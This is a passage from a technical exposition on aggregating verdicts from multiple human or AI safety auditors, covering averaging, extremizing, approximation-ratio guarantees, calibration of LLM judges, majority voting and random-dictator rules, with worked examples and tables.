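The lowest value in the last column is 0.706, at a correlation of about 0.354. The guarantee is weakest at this moderate correlation, where the verdicts are similar enough to limit the benefit of averaging but not enough to imply that each auditor knows most of what there is to know. High correlation gives a high ratio only under projective substitutes. In the XOR example, both auditors always give the same verdict, yet the ratio is zero.

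The general proof also covers auditors of unequal accuracy and larger panels. For every pair, Neyman and Roughgarden show that the difference between the verdicts must be large unless the two auditors already improve a lot on the prior or have little to learn from each other. They then add these inequalities over all pairs. Because of diminishing returns, the amount an auditor would learn from the whole panel is at most the sum of the amounts that auditor would learn from each colleague separately.

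The figure of 1.866 compares two worst-case guarantees, so the average doesn't always improve on the prior 1.866 times as much as a random auditor does. For example, if all the auditors have identical evidence, both rules have a ratio of 1 and averaging does no better than trusting one auditor at random.

### How much better any rule could do

A client who sees only the verdicts can't do much better than average them. To prove this, Neyman and Roughgarden consider auditors who each hold an independent part of the answer. Suppose five auditors each count the faults in a different fifth of a system, and the client wants the total. Each fifth has 10 faults on average, so each auditor reports their own count plus 40 for the rest. If they find 11, 12, 9, 10 and 13 faults, the total is 55, but their verdicts are 51, 52, 49, 50 and 53, which average 51.

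The average moves only a fifth of the way from the prior of 50 to the truth, whatever the counts are, so its squared error is (4/5)², or 64%, of the prior's. The approximation ratio is 0.36 for five auditors and 2/k − 1/k² for k auditors. Someone who knew the prior could add the sum of the five departures from 50 back to 50 and get exactly 55. But a client who doesn't know the prior can't tell whether verdicts near 51 mean that the counts are unusually high or that systems of this kind usually have about 51 faults.

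If the counts follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, no rule based on the verdicts alone has a higher guaranteed ratio than averaging them. Neyman and Roughgarden show that any better rule could be used to construct an estimate of the mean with a lower worst-case squared error than the average of the observations. A classical result in statistics is that no such estimate exists.

For two auditors, this argument gives an upper limit of 0.75, but the true limit is lower. Neyman and Roughgarden construct two information structures in which each auditor reports 1 or −1 and every pair of verdicts is equally likely in both. If the auditors disagree, the pooled estimate is about 0.91 in one structure and −0.91 in the other. The client can't tell which structure applies, so the safest answer is 0, which is also the average. If both auditors report 1, the client has to answer 1, because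 everybody may already know that Y is 1. No rule can therefore guarantee more than 0.706, which averaging achieves.

The guarantees for small panels are as follows:

| Number of auditors | Random auditor, weak substitutes | Average, projective substitutes | Upper limit for any rule without the prior, projective substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.556 |
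| 4 | 0.250 | 0.409 | 0.438 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.360 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.265 |

### Why the guarantee shrinks as the panel grows

The approximation ratio compares the average with the pooled evidence, and every auditor with new evidence raises that standard. The table therefore doesn't show that a client should hire as few auditors as possible.

Suppose Y is the sum of ten independent pieces, each with variance 1, and each auditor holds a different piece. The prior's expected squared error is 10.

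| Number of auditors | Improvement from the average | Improvement from the pooled evidence | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 10 | 0.19 |

The average gets slowly more accurate with each added auditor, but the ratio falls because the pooled evidence improves much faster. With ten auditors, the pooled evidence would reveal the answer exactly, while the average would still have an expected squared error of 8.1. The falling ratio is a reason to have the auditors share their findings instead of only their verdicts.

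Additional auditors can still do harm if they know less than the existing ones. Suppose one auditor knows Y exactly and the client adds four others who know nothing and report the prior. The average then moves only a fifth of the way from the prior to the truth, and its approximation ratio falls from 1 to 0.36. This is the same ratio as for five auditors in the table, where the extra auditors had improved the average. The ratio alone therefore can't tell a client whether enlarging the panel was a good idea. (Picking one of these five at random would be worse still, with a ratio of 0.2.)

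### Whether AI auditors meet the assumptions

The identity behind averaging holds for any numbers, but the 1/k and 1.866/k guarantees hold only if auditors behave as the model assumes. Real auditors may deviate from those assumptions in several ways.

In the model, all auditors start from the same prior, so two who see the same evidence must report the same number. The experts in the malware workshop read the same file and gave estimates from 30% to 50%. This is consistent with the model if their professional experience counts as part of their evidence. But if they started from different assumptions about criminals, they had no common prior and the theorem doesn't apply. AI auditors that interpret the same safety rules differently are a harder case, because they may not be estimating the same Y.

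Auditors must also be calibrated, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give reason to doubt that small AI models are. They asked AI judges for the probability that a given answer was correct, in eight kinds of task from arithmetic to summarising. The main comparisons used eight open models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.414, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. These judges would have left a client worse off than having no audit, though larger models may well be better calibrated.

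The accuracy of a judge's probabilities also depends on how they are obtained. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a test in which a judge estimated, for 490 pairs of answers, the probability that the first was better. When the judge's stated probabilities averaged 88%, the first answer won 76% of the time, and when they averaged 69%, the first answer won 46% of the time. Probabilities taken from the model's internal scores for its next word were further from the actual win rates. In the highest group, they averaged 98%, but the first answer won only 61% of the time.

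Miscalibration can break the guarantee even if the evidence is substitutable. In the example of the two watched runs, the evidence satisfies projective substitutes, and the average of two calibrated verdicts has a ratio of 0.80. If both auditors are overconfident and jump to 67% or 33% after one run, the average's ratio falls to 0.56, below the guaranteed 0.706. The random auditor's ratio is then −1.67, below the guaranteed 0.5.

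A client with some known answers can correct miscalibrated verdicts, but a correction that works on one task may fail on another. In Afrin and Shihab's study, a standard correction fitted on a different task did harm in 34% of cases. A simpler one, fitted to 16 known answers from the new task, did harm in 9%. They also prove that, without assumptions about how tasks differ, a method needs some known answers from a new task to guarantee calibration on it. An audit client would therefore need a few test cases with known answers, which may be hard to get for rare or catastrophic risks.

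Calibration is also not enough. An auditor with decisive evidence who always reports the prior is calibrated, but a panel of such auditors would have an approximation ratio of zero. The model requires each verdict to reflect everything the auditor knows. If a client corrects verdicts using past results, any guarantee covers only a share of the information in the reported numbers taken together, not of the information the auditors saw.

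Honest reporting matters for the same reason. If the two auditors who watch different runs both want to please the developer and report 10 points less than they believe, the average's expected squared error rises from 233 to 333, well above the prior's 278. Neyman lists strategic and biased experts among the problems the theorem leaves open. Chen and colleagues point to later work on adversarial experts and on experts who neglect base rates.

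Neyman and Roughgarden show how a client can reward auditors for disclosing evidence. The client secretly assigns the auditors to teams, and each auditor decides whether to reveal their evidence. The client then announces the teams and who has revealed their evidence. Each team predicts the client's new estimate and earns a higher reward the closer its prediction is. Revealing one's evidence is always the best choice if and only if the evidence is projective substitutes. This result assumes that auditors can withhold evidence but not fake it, and that the client knows the information structure.

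Finally, the verdicts must be numerical estimates of Y. Probabilities qualify, because the probability of an event is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Pass-or-fail verdicts don't qualify, because an auditor who is 51% sure a system is unsafe and one who is 99% sure may both fail it. The best rule for combining pass-or-fail verdicts can be quite different. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Itai Arieli and others on experts who give only yes-or-no recommendations. If the panel is large, the unique best rule under several standard worst-case criteria is to follow one expert picked at random.

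## How overlapping evidence limits every way of combining verdicts

The average does badly in the worst case partly because the client knows nothing except the verdicts. When five auditors hold separate evidence, the average captures 36% of what they know together. A client who also knows the prior and that the evidence is separate can add up the five verdicts' departures from the prior and recover all of it. But when the auditors share some of their evidence and hold the rest privately, even a client who knows exactly who holds what often can't recover the pooled estimate from the verdicts.

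### Evidence as a sum of pieces

Researchers often study overlap with the partial information model. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) introduced it for probabilities, and *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) extended it to other quantities. In the version that Neyman uses, the quantity Y is the prior plus a sum of independent pieces of evidence, each zero on average and held by a particular group of auditors. An auditor's verdict is the prior plus the pieces that auditor holds. Three auditors can have up to seven pieces: one for each auditor alone, one for each pair, and one that all three hold. Evidence of this kind always satisfies projective substitutes, so the guarantee for averaging applies.

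In this model, the variance of an auditor's verdicts across cases is the total variance of the pieces of evidence the auditor holds, and the covariance of two auditors' verdicts is the variance of the pieces they share. Satopää, Jensen and their co-authors therefore use variance to measure how much information an auditor has and covariance to measure overlap. A client with enough past verdicts can estimate both without knowing any outcomes. Older models treated each forecast as the truth plus random noise, so high variance meant more error, and averaging was the natural way to reduce it. When forecasts differ because people know different things, high variance means more information. Satopää and colleagues also cite a result that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never the best possible estimate, whatever evidence the forecasts are based on.

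The pieces stand for the evidence people use, not all the evidence available to them. In one of the data sets, 416 students guessed the weights of 20 people from the same photographs. In the model, their guesses differ because they relied on different parts of each picture. One could describe the malware experts in the same way. However, the model cannot represent two people who use the same fact and draw opposite conclusions from it.

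### When the same verdicts call for different answers

The right response to identical verdicts depends on how much the evidence overlaps. Satopää and colleagues show this in the 2014 paper with a coin that is either fair or two-headed. In audit terms, suppose a system breaks a safety rule either in every run or in half of its runs, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Two auditors each see one run with a violation, and each reports a probability of 2/3 that the system is the worse kind. The right combined probability is 2/3 if they watched the same run and 4/5 if they watched different runs.

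In this case, a client who knows whether the auditors watched the same run can estimate as well from their verdicts as from their pooled evidence. That isn't true in general, so the 2014 paper distinguishes two limits on accuracy. The first is set by the best estimate from the pooled evidence, and the second by the best estimate that someone who knows the whole information structure could make from the verdicts alone. The gap between them reflects what the auditors know that can't be recovered from their verdicts.

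### One common piece and five private ones

Neyman found a simple structure in which this gap is large. Suppose five auditors have all read the developer's test report, and each has also run one private test. The truth is the sum of the prior, one piece of evidence from the shared report, and one piece from each private test. Each of the six pieces is normally distributed with variance 1, and the client knows all of this.

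If all five verdicts are 1 unit above the prior, the common piece could be +1 and the private pieces zero, which would put the truth 1 unit above the prior. The common piece could also be zero and every private piece +1, which would put the truth 5 units above. The client should attribute more of the shift to the common piece, because one unusual piece of evidence is more likely than five that all point the same way. The best estimate is 1.67 units above the prior.

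In general, the client adds up the five departures from the prior and multiplies the sum by some weight w. The sum contains the common piece five times and each private piece once.

1. With w = 1/5, which gives the average, the estimate counts the common piece correctly but only a fifth of each private piece.
2. With w = 1, it counts the private pieces correctly but the common piece five times.
3. The expected squared error is (1 − 5w)² + 5(1 − w)², which is lowest at w = 1/3. The estimate then counts the common piece 5/3 times and each private piece 1/3 times, so it is off by 2/3 on all six.

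| Estimate | Expected squared error | Improvement on the prior | Approximation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random auditor | 4 | 2 | 0.333 |
| Average of the five | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.467 |
| Best possible rule | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.556 |
| Pooled evidence | 0 | 6 | 1 |

More elaborate formulas don't reduce the error that remains at w = 1/3. That error is uncorrelated with every verdict, which for normally distributed quantities means that the verdicts contain no information about it.

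For k auditors, the best weight is 2/(k + 1), and no rule has a ratio above 4k/(k + 1)², which falls toward zero as k grows. Pooling the evidence improves on the prior by k + 1 units, while the improvement from averaging the verdicts approaches only 3 units and the improvement from the best rule approaches only 4. With a thousand auditors, the client could gain 1,001 units by pooling their evidence but less than 4 by combining their verdicts.

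Equal variances are the worst case for this kind of structure. If the common piece had ten times or one tenth the variance of each private piece, the best ratio for five auditors would be 0.79. It would approach 1 if the common piece became negligible or overwhelming. Mixed evidence lowers the ratio because the client cannot tell how much of each verdict is repetition.

Averaging still achieves 84% of the best rule's improvement here. A client who wants more should therefore probably work less on the formula and more on getting the auditors to report something besides a verdict.

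### A blind spot that leaves every ratio unchanged

Suppose the truth also depends on a sixth independent test that nobody ran, and that this test contributes a variance of 6. The prior's expected squared error rises from 6 to 12. The verdicts don't change, and neither do the improvements and ratios in the table. But the average now removes only 2.8 of 12 units, or 23% of the prior's error, instead of 47%. The best possible rule removes 28%, and even the pooled evidence removes only half.

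The auditors are still calibrated, and a client can't detect the blind spot from their verdicts alone. The client would also need to know how much the true values vary from case to case, and find that the verdicts account for little of that variation. Examples with large blind spots are easy to construct. In one simulation in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), forecasters with highly overlapping information together knew only 32% of the total.

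### Moving the average away from the prior

Since the average usually stays too close to the prior, a client who knows the prior can extremize it:

extremized verdict = average + (d − 1) × (average − prior)

Setting the factor d to 1 gives the plain average, and a larger d moves the estimate further from the prior. When the two auditors watch different runs and both see a violation, a factor of 1.29 moves the estimate from 55.6% to 57.2%, closer to the justified 60%. Over all cases, the same factor raises the approximation ratio from 0.80 to 0.92.

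People had extremized forecasts for years by trial and error before there was much theory behind it. Neyman and Roughgarden derived a factor that comes with a guarantee for any evidence that satisfies projective substitutes:

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

| Number of auditors | Factor d | Guaranteed ratio | Upper limit for any rule that knows the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
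| 3 | 1.42 | 0.596 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 1.48 | 0.488 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.412 | 0.556 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 0.356 | 0.490 |
| 7 | 1.58 | 0.314 | 0.438 |

As the panel grows, the factor approaches √3 (about 1.73) and the guarantee approaches about 2.598/k, compared with 1.866/k for the plain average. With five auditors, the guarantee is 0.412, while no rule can guarantee more than 0.360 without the prior.

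If the evidence fits the partial information model, a slightly larger factor does even better. With five auditors and d = 5/3, the estimate multiplies each piece of evidence held by m auditors by m/3. Each piece is therefore counted at between 1/3 and 5/3 of its true size, an error of at most 2/3 of that size. The ratio is then at least 1 − (2/3)² = 0.556, however the pieces overlap. This matches the limit from the common-piece example, so no rule can guarantee more.

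Despite the guarantee, extremizing can lower the ratio in some cases. If the five auditors hold separate, equally informative pieces of evidence, the factor of 1.53 raises the ratio from 0.36 to 0.52. If they all hold the same evidence, the average is already perfect by this measure, and extremizing lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.72. Larger factors are riskier. A factor of 5 would be exactly right for the separate pieces, but with identical evidence it would give a ratio of −15, far worse than ignoring the auditors.

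The right amount depends on how strongly the verdicts are correlated. Assume, as before, k calibrated auditors whose verdicts all have variance s² and forecast correlation r. A calibrated verdict's covariance with the truth equals its own variance, so the extremized average improves on the prior by

s² × (2d − d² × [r + (1 − r)/k])

The best factor is 1 divided by the bracket. For five auditors, the improvements are as follows, as multiples of a random auditor's:

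| Forecast correlation | Plain average | Extremized by 1.53 | Extremized by the best factor | Best factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 2.59 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extremizing by 1.53 beats the plain average only if the correlation is below about 0.74. Above 0.85, it does worse than trusting one auditor at random. A client can estimate the correlation from past verdicts and, if the correlation is high, should probably use the plain average.

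All this assumes calibrated auditors. If the two auditors who watch different runs are overconfident and move to 67% or 33%, extremizing their average by 1.29 raises its expected squared error from 247 to 296. The prior's error is 278, so the client would have been better off without an audit.

### Which prior an AI audit could use

Extremizing needs a prior, and it may not be obvious what that is. In the malware workshop, the five estimates averaged 36%. With a prior of 25%, the factor of 1.53 would raise this to 42%. With a prior of 50%, it would lower it to 29%. The organisers' 25% for an attacker without a model doesn't settle the matter. (The experts had also read the same files, which is a reason not to extremize at all.)

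People who forecast yes-or-no events often extremize by moving the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, which amounts to using a prior of 50%. This is dangerous for rare harms. If the prior probability of a disaster is 1% and five auditors report 5% on average, their evidence has raised the probability. Moving the average further from the 1% prior gives 7%, while moving it towards 0% gives less than 5%.

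Satopää and colleagues list three ways to get a prior: the client can choose it, compute it from past outcomes, or estimate it from the forecasts themselves. Past outcomes might work for, say, the share of runs in which a model breaks a rule, if the new model resembles earlier ones. Catastrophes that have never happened provide no such record. Past verdicts can be used instead of outcomes because, over many cases, calibrated auditors' verdicts average out to the prior. But if all the auditors have always been too optimistic, this prior will be too. That leaves the client's own judgement, and mistakes in it affect the final estimate. With a factor of 1.53, a prior that is 10 points too high makes the final estimate 5.3 points too low.

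The prior is also supposed to include whatever the auditors all know. In the common-piece example, a client who read the developer's test report could adjust the prior to reflect it. Everything else in the verdicts would then be private evidence, which the client could add up.

### Asking auditors to predict each other's verdicts

A client who can't interpret the common evidence can still learn what it implies by also asking one auditor to predict another's verdict, as Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*.

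Suppose the client wants to know the number of faults in a system. The prior is 50, the common piece adds 3, and the five private pieces are +1, −2, +2, 0 and +1, so the true number is 55. The auditors report 54, 51, 55, 53 and 54, which average 53.4. The client then asks auditor 1 to predict auditor 2's report. Auditor 1 knows that auditor 2 has seen the common piece but doesn't know what auditor 2's private test showed, so the best prediction is 53. The verdicts differ from 53 by +1, −2, +2, 0 and +1. Adding these differences to 53 gives the true number, 55, without the client needing to know the prior.

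One question per auditor is still enough when groups of auditors share pieces of evidence in more complicated ways. The first auditor gives an ordinary verdict. Each later auditor, without seeing the earlier answers, reports their own estimate minus the total they expect the earlier auditors to have given. The sum of all the answers then counts each piece of evidence once, in the answer of the first auditor who holds it.

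The best ratio a client can guarantee by asking d questions of a panel of n auditors is d/n. One question guarantees 1/n, the same as trusting one auditor at random. With five auditors, three questions guarantee 0.6, which is more than five ordinary verdicts can guarantee.

Frongillo and colleagues also examine how much auditors need to reason about each other. Their formula gives the exact best guarantee for a panel of five when the client combines the answers linearly and can ask as many questions as needed. The guarantee is 0.556 if auditors report only their own verdicts, and 0.918 if they may also predict one colleague's verdict. The client can reach 0.918 with the five verdicts and one prediction for each of the ten pairs. If auditors may also predict a colleague's prediction of a third auditor's verdict, the guarantee rises to 0.988.

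These results depend on auditors knowing what kind of evidence their colleagues have. An auditor who has never seen a colleague's methods can only guess at that colleague's verdict, and the guess won't isolate the evidence they share. The scheme also pays auditor 1 for predicting auditor 2's verdict accurately, and auditor 2 for being close to the truth. These incentives work for the number of violations in next month's logs, but not for a risk whose true size nobody will ever learn. Finally, the model assumes that every relevant piece of evidence is known to at least one auditor, so these questions can't uncover a blind spot that all the auditors share.

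### What it means when auditors come to agree

Instead of designing questions, a client could have two auditors talk until they agree. Robert Aumann observed in 1976 that two rational people with the same prior can reach agreement by taking turns stating their estimates. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that how much they need to say depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know. But they may agree on a poor estimate. In the XOR example, the auditors' estimates agree from the start, so exchanging them doesn't help.

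Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, found a condition that rules this out, which they call rectangle substitutes. Suppose a conversation has narrowed each auditor's possible evidence to a set. For every such pair of sets, learning the first auditor's exact evidence must be worth no more to someone who already knows the second's exact evidence than to someone who knows only the two sets.

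The theorem applies to quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. If two auditors' estimates have an expected squared distance of at most ε from their midpoint, each has an expected squared distance of at most 10ε^(1/3) from the pooled estimate. The proof's main idea is to cut the scale into short intervals.

1. If the auditors nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same interval. The second auditor would therefore learn little from hearing which interval contains the first auditor's estimate.
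2. Once that interval is known, the rest of the first auditor's evidence can move the first auditor's own estimate only within it.
3. By the substitutes condition, that remaining evidence would improve the second auditor's estimate no more than it improves the first's. The second auditor must therefore already be close to the pooled estimate.

The bound is very loose. Always answering 50% gives an expected squared distance of at most 0.25, and the theorem guarantees something better only if the auditors' typical (root-mean-square) gap is below about 0.8 percentage points. The gap also has to be small across all the cases that might have arisen, so one pair of matching reports proves little. For example, the auditors who watch different runs give the same estimate whenever both see a violation, but that estimate is too low.

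"Accuracy" here means closeness to the estimate based on the pooled evidence. Frongillo and colleagues sometimes call this estimate "the truth", because it is the best one the two people can make. Two auditors who have read the same misleading report will agree at once and be perfectly accurate in this sense. In the blind-spot example, auditors who pooled all their evidence by talking would still have half of the original error.

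For rare disasters, the choice of how to measure agreement matters. Estimates of one in a hundred and one in ten billion are very close in squared distance, though most clients would call that a serious disagreement. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner prove similar results for other measures, including one based on the logarithmic score, under which these two estimates are far apart.

### What calibration alone can reveal

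Two papers from July 2026 ask what a client can do with auditors who are known to be calibrated but whose evidence may overlap in any way at all. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give an example with two weather forecasters:

| Part of the period | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Average | Actual frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
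| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The last column can be worked out without any weather records. Forecaster 2 says 2/3 only in the first third, so by calibration it must rain on 2/3 of those days. Forecaster 1 says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on 1/3 of the days in that whole period. The rain in the first third already accounts for all of those days, so it never rains in the middle third. The correct forecast when both forecasters say 1/3 is therefore zero. The average captures only 44% of the improvement on the prior that is possible using both forecasts.

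Usually the pattern narrows down the answer but doesn't determine it, so Guo and colleagues look for the decision rule with the highest guaranteed payoff across everything that calibration allows. If the forecasters are perfectly calibrated, this payoff is at least as high as that from following the best single forecaster, even one picked in hindsight. It can still be lower than the payoff to someone who knew the information structure, as in one of their examples, where the two are 1.64 and 1.67 per decision. An audit client would need enough past cases to know how often each combination of verdicts occurs, but wouldn't need to know how those cases turned out.

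In *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, Tang and Zhang (2026) try to build a new calibrated expert out of existing ones. Suppose users send a model three equally common types of request. One auditor can't tell types A and B apart and reports a 30% risk for both, and 70% for type C. Another reports 10% for type A and 60% for both B and C. If both are calibrated, the risks must be 10%, 50% and 70%, so a combined auditor that reports these is more informative than either. Computers can find such improvements efficiently if the new auditor may randomize its reports. If it must always give the same report for the same type of request, the problem is NP-hard even with two auditors, so there is probably no efficient general method.

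Tang and Zhang assume that the client knows how common each type of case is and what each expert would report for it. This assumption is demanding for human auditors, who are too expensive to consult on thousands of practice cases. It is more realistic for AI auditors, because a client can run them on as many cases as needed and record their answers, although someone would still have to check that the auditors are calibrated.

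## Yes-or-no verdicts and findings that settle the question

Auditors often give a pass or a fail instead of a number. A client can still average these verdicts by counting each fail as 1 and each pass as 0, and the share of fails then has an expected squared error no higher than a random auditor's. But a client who must either release a system or hold it back will usually round that share to a majority vote, which can have a higher expected squared error than a random auditor's verdict.

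### When a majority does worse than one auditor

Suppose three auditors each judge ten systems, and each is right about six of them. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, since 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, listed all 28 ways the right and wrong answers could coincide, and the majority's accuracy ranged from 40% to 90%.

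Both extremes follow from counting. The three auditors give 18 correct verdicts between them.

- **Best case.** The majority needs two correct verdicts to be right about a system, so 18 are enough for at most nine systems. This happens when exactly two auditors are right about each of nine systems and nobody is right about the tenth.
- **Worst case.** A system that the majority gets right has at most three correct verdicts, and one that it gets wrong has at most one. If the majority is right about m systems, then 18 ≤ 3m + (10 − m), so m is at least 4. This happens when all three auditors are right about four systems and only one is right about each of the other six.

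Knowing how strongly the auditors' errors are correlated doesn't tell the client which case applies. Two of the 28 patterns show this:

| Number of systems, out of ten | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| All three auditors right | 4 | 2 |
| Exactly two right | 0 | 6 |
| Exactly one right | 6 | 0 |
| None right | 0 | 2 |
| **Majority right** | **4** | **8** |
| Random auditor right (expected) | 6 | 6 |

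In both patterns, any two auditors are both wrong about two systems, so a client who compares auditors in pairs finds the same error correlation. The auditors also disagree equally often, and the share of fail verdicts has the same mean squared error, 0.267. But when the vote splits, the lone dissenter is always right in pattern A and always wrong in pattern B.

For three auditors, a simple formula gives the difference between the two rules:

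majority's error rate − random auditor's error rate = (share of cases with exactly two auditors wrong − share with exactly one wrong) ÷ 3

If one of three auditors is wrong, the majority is right, and an auditor picked at random is wrong with probability 1/3. If two are wrong, the majority is wrong, and a random auditor is wrong with probability 2/3. If all three agree, both rules give the same answer. Majority voting is therefore more accurate than picking an auditor at random whenever the majority is right in more than half of split votes.

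Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, extend this condition to panels of any size. They call a panel competent if its majority is right at least as often as it is wrong among close votes, wherever the cutoff for "close" is set. They prove that a competent panel's majority never has a higher error rate than a member chosen at random. The condition held on all the tasks they tested, which included recognising images and classifying film reviews. Each panel consisted of models of the same kind, so these tests are only weak evidence about auditors who use different methods.

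As the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, without that condition the majority can be wrong at most twice as often as a random auditor, because it is wrong only when at least half of the auditors are. With three auditors, at least two must be wrong, so the limit is 1.5 times, as in the worst case above, where the error rate rises from 40% to 60%. According to *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020), the majority does better than a random member in most real situations. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) describes the opposite extreme, in which slightly more than half of the voters are right in every case, so the majority is always right even though a random voter is hardly better than a coin flip.

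Overlapping evidence limits how much voting can help, much as it limits averaging. Theisen and colleagues show that a competent panel's majority can reduce the error rate by at most the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree. If auditors are wrong 10% of the time and two of them disagree about 2% of systems, the majority is still wrong at least 8% of the time.

### Why a random auditor can be the safest choice

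A client who doesn't know how the auditors' errors coincide may want the rule with the best worst case. *A Random Dictator Is All You Need*, by Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, finds that this rule is often to trust one auditor at random, whom the paper calls the random dictator. The paper assumes that there are two possible truths, such as safe and unsafe, and that the auditors are equally reliable and honestly recommend whichever is more likely on their own evidence. The client knows the prior and how often each auditor raises false alarms and misses real faults, but not how the auditors are correlated.

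Trusting one auditor at random gives the client the highest guaranteed probability of being right, whatever the size of the panel. In the example with three auditors, this rule is right 60% of the time regardless of how their errors coincide. No rule can guarantee more, because the auditors might always give the same verdict, in which case three are no more accurate than one.

Arieli and colleagues also consider regret, here meaning how much less often the client is right than someone who sees the same votes and knows the correlation. In pattern A, that person would accept unanimous verdicts, side with the dissenter in every split vote, and always be right. In pattern B, they would follow the majority. A client who can't tell the patterns apart doesn't know whether to side with the dissenter or the majority. When the votes split, a randomly chosen auditor is in the majority two thirds of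 the time, so trusting one at random makes the client right 60% of the time overall in both patterns.

Trusting one auditor at random is the only rule that minimises worst-case regret if the false-alarm rate and the miss rate are both at least 1/n, where n is the number of auditors. This condition requires at least three auditors if both error rates are 40%, and at least ten if both are 10%. Majority voting can have very high regret. In a large panel of auditors who are barely better than chance, errors can be correlated so that the majority is almost always wrong, while someone who knew the correlation would always be right.

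A different rule can work better for small panels. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe, and two auditors each fail 50% of the unsafe systems and 10% of the safe ones. When they disagree, trusting one at random is a coin flip, and its worst-case regret is 0.30. Arieli and colleagues' formula for two auditors instead treats the system as unsafe 92% of the time, which reduces the regret to 0.09. A fail is much stronger evidence than a pass here because these auditors rarely raise false alarms.

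When the auditors are not equally reliable, the safest rule is to follow the best one. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, prove this for a client who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are correlated, and who must choose between two actions when there are two possible truths. In their example, a health agency must decide whether to give patients a treatment that helps people with Covid but harms people with flu. One study relates the two diseases to coughing and another to fever, but nobody has studied both symptoms together. Going by the cough alone guarantees an average payoff of 8.5 per patient, and the fever alone guarantees 6.5. No way of using both symptoms guarantees more than 8.5.

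Using several sources becomes worthwhile when there are several decisions to make. If the agency adds a second treatment, for flu, it can guarantee 17 by using cough to decide on one treatment and fever to decide on the other, compared with 15 if it uses either symptom alone for both. A third symptom, headache, would be the best single guide to both treatments, with a guarantee of 16, but the agency can ignore it because it is not the best guide to either one. An audit client might likewise do better with a specialist for each decision than with several generalists.

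De Oliveira and colleagues also show that knowing why sources are correlated may not help. For example, a client might know that the auditors' verdicts are correlated only because they all draw on the same developer documents. Any pattern of correlation could arise that way, so the worst case stays the same.

These results are about protecting against patterns that may be rare. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) trained 100 image classifiers, each on 20,000 pictures drawn at random from the same 50,000, so any two shared about 40% of their training pictures. Each classifier was about 85% accurate at deciding whether a picture belonged to a particular category. Majority voting was about 96% accurate, and following one classifier at random did clearly worse. A client with a record of past cases should therefore check how split votes usually turned out before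 giving up on majority voting.

### Independence, predictions and bribes

If auditors' errors are independent given the true answer, the worst patterns can't occur. Kuncheva and colleagues calculate that, in that case, a majority vote among auditors who are each right 60% of the time is right 68.3% of the time with five auditors and 73.3% with nine.

With two auditors there is no majority when they disagree, so independence helps less. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, look at a client who knows neither the prior nor how reliable the two auditors are. They also ask whether it helps if each auditor predicts the other's recommendation. Their regret compares the client with someone who sees the auditors' actual evidence and knows how it relates to the truth. The lowest worst-case regrets are as follows:

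| Assumptions | Recommendations only | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Any evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent evidence, rule can't randomise | 0.5 | 0.333 |
| Independent evidence, rule may randomise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independent evidence, equally reliable auditors | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| The same, if different evidence always leads to different recommendations and the rule may randomise | 0.172 | about 0.167 |

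In the first row, a client who always follows the same auditor has a regret of at most 0.5, because an auditor who follows their own evidence is right at least half the time. With evidence like the XOR example, no rule can do better, and the auditors' predictions are as uninformative as their recommendations.

Predictions help most in the second row, where the client sides with whichever auditor better predicted the other's recommendation. But a client can achieve 0.25 without using predictions by flipping a coin when the auditors disagree, which is equivalent to trusting one auditor at random. Predictions were much more useful when auditors reported numbers, because the client could subtract the evidence they shared.

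Clients can also make better use of independent evidence when auditors report probabilities. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the prior probability of rain is 30% and each of two forecasters reports either 10% or 50%. If both report 50% and their evidence is independent given the weather, the correct combined forecast is 70%. Yes-or-no forecasts would not show how far each forecaster had moved from the prior.

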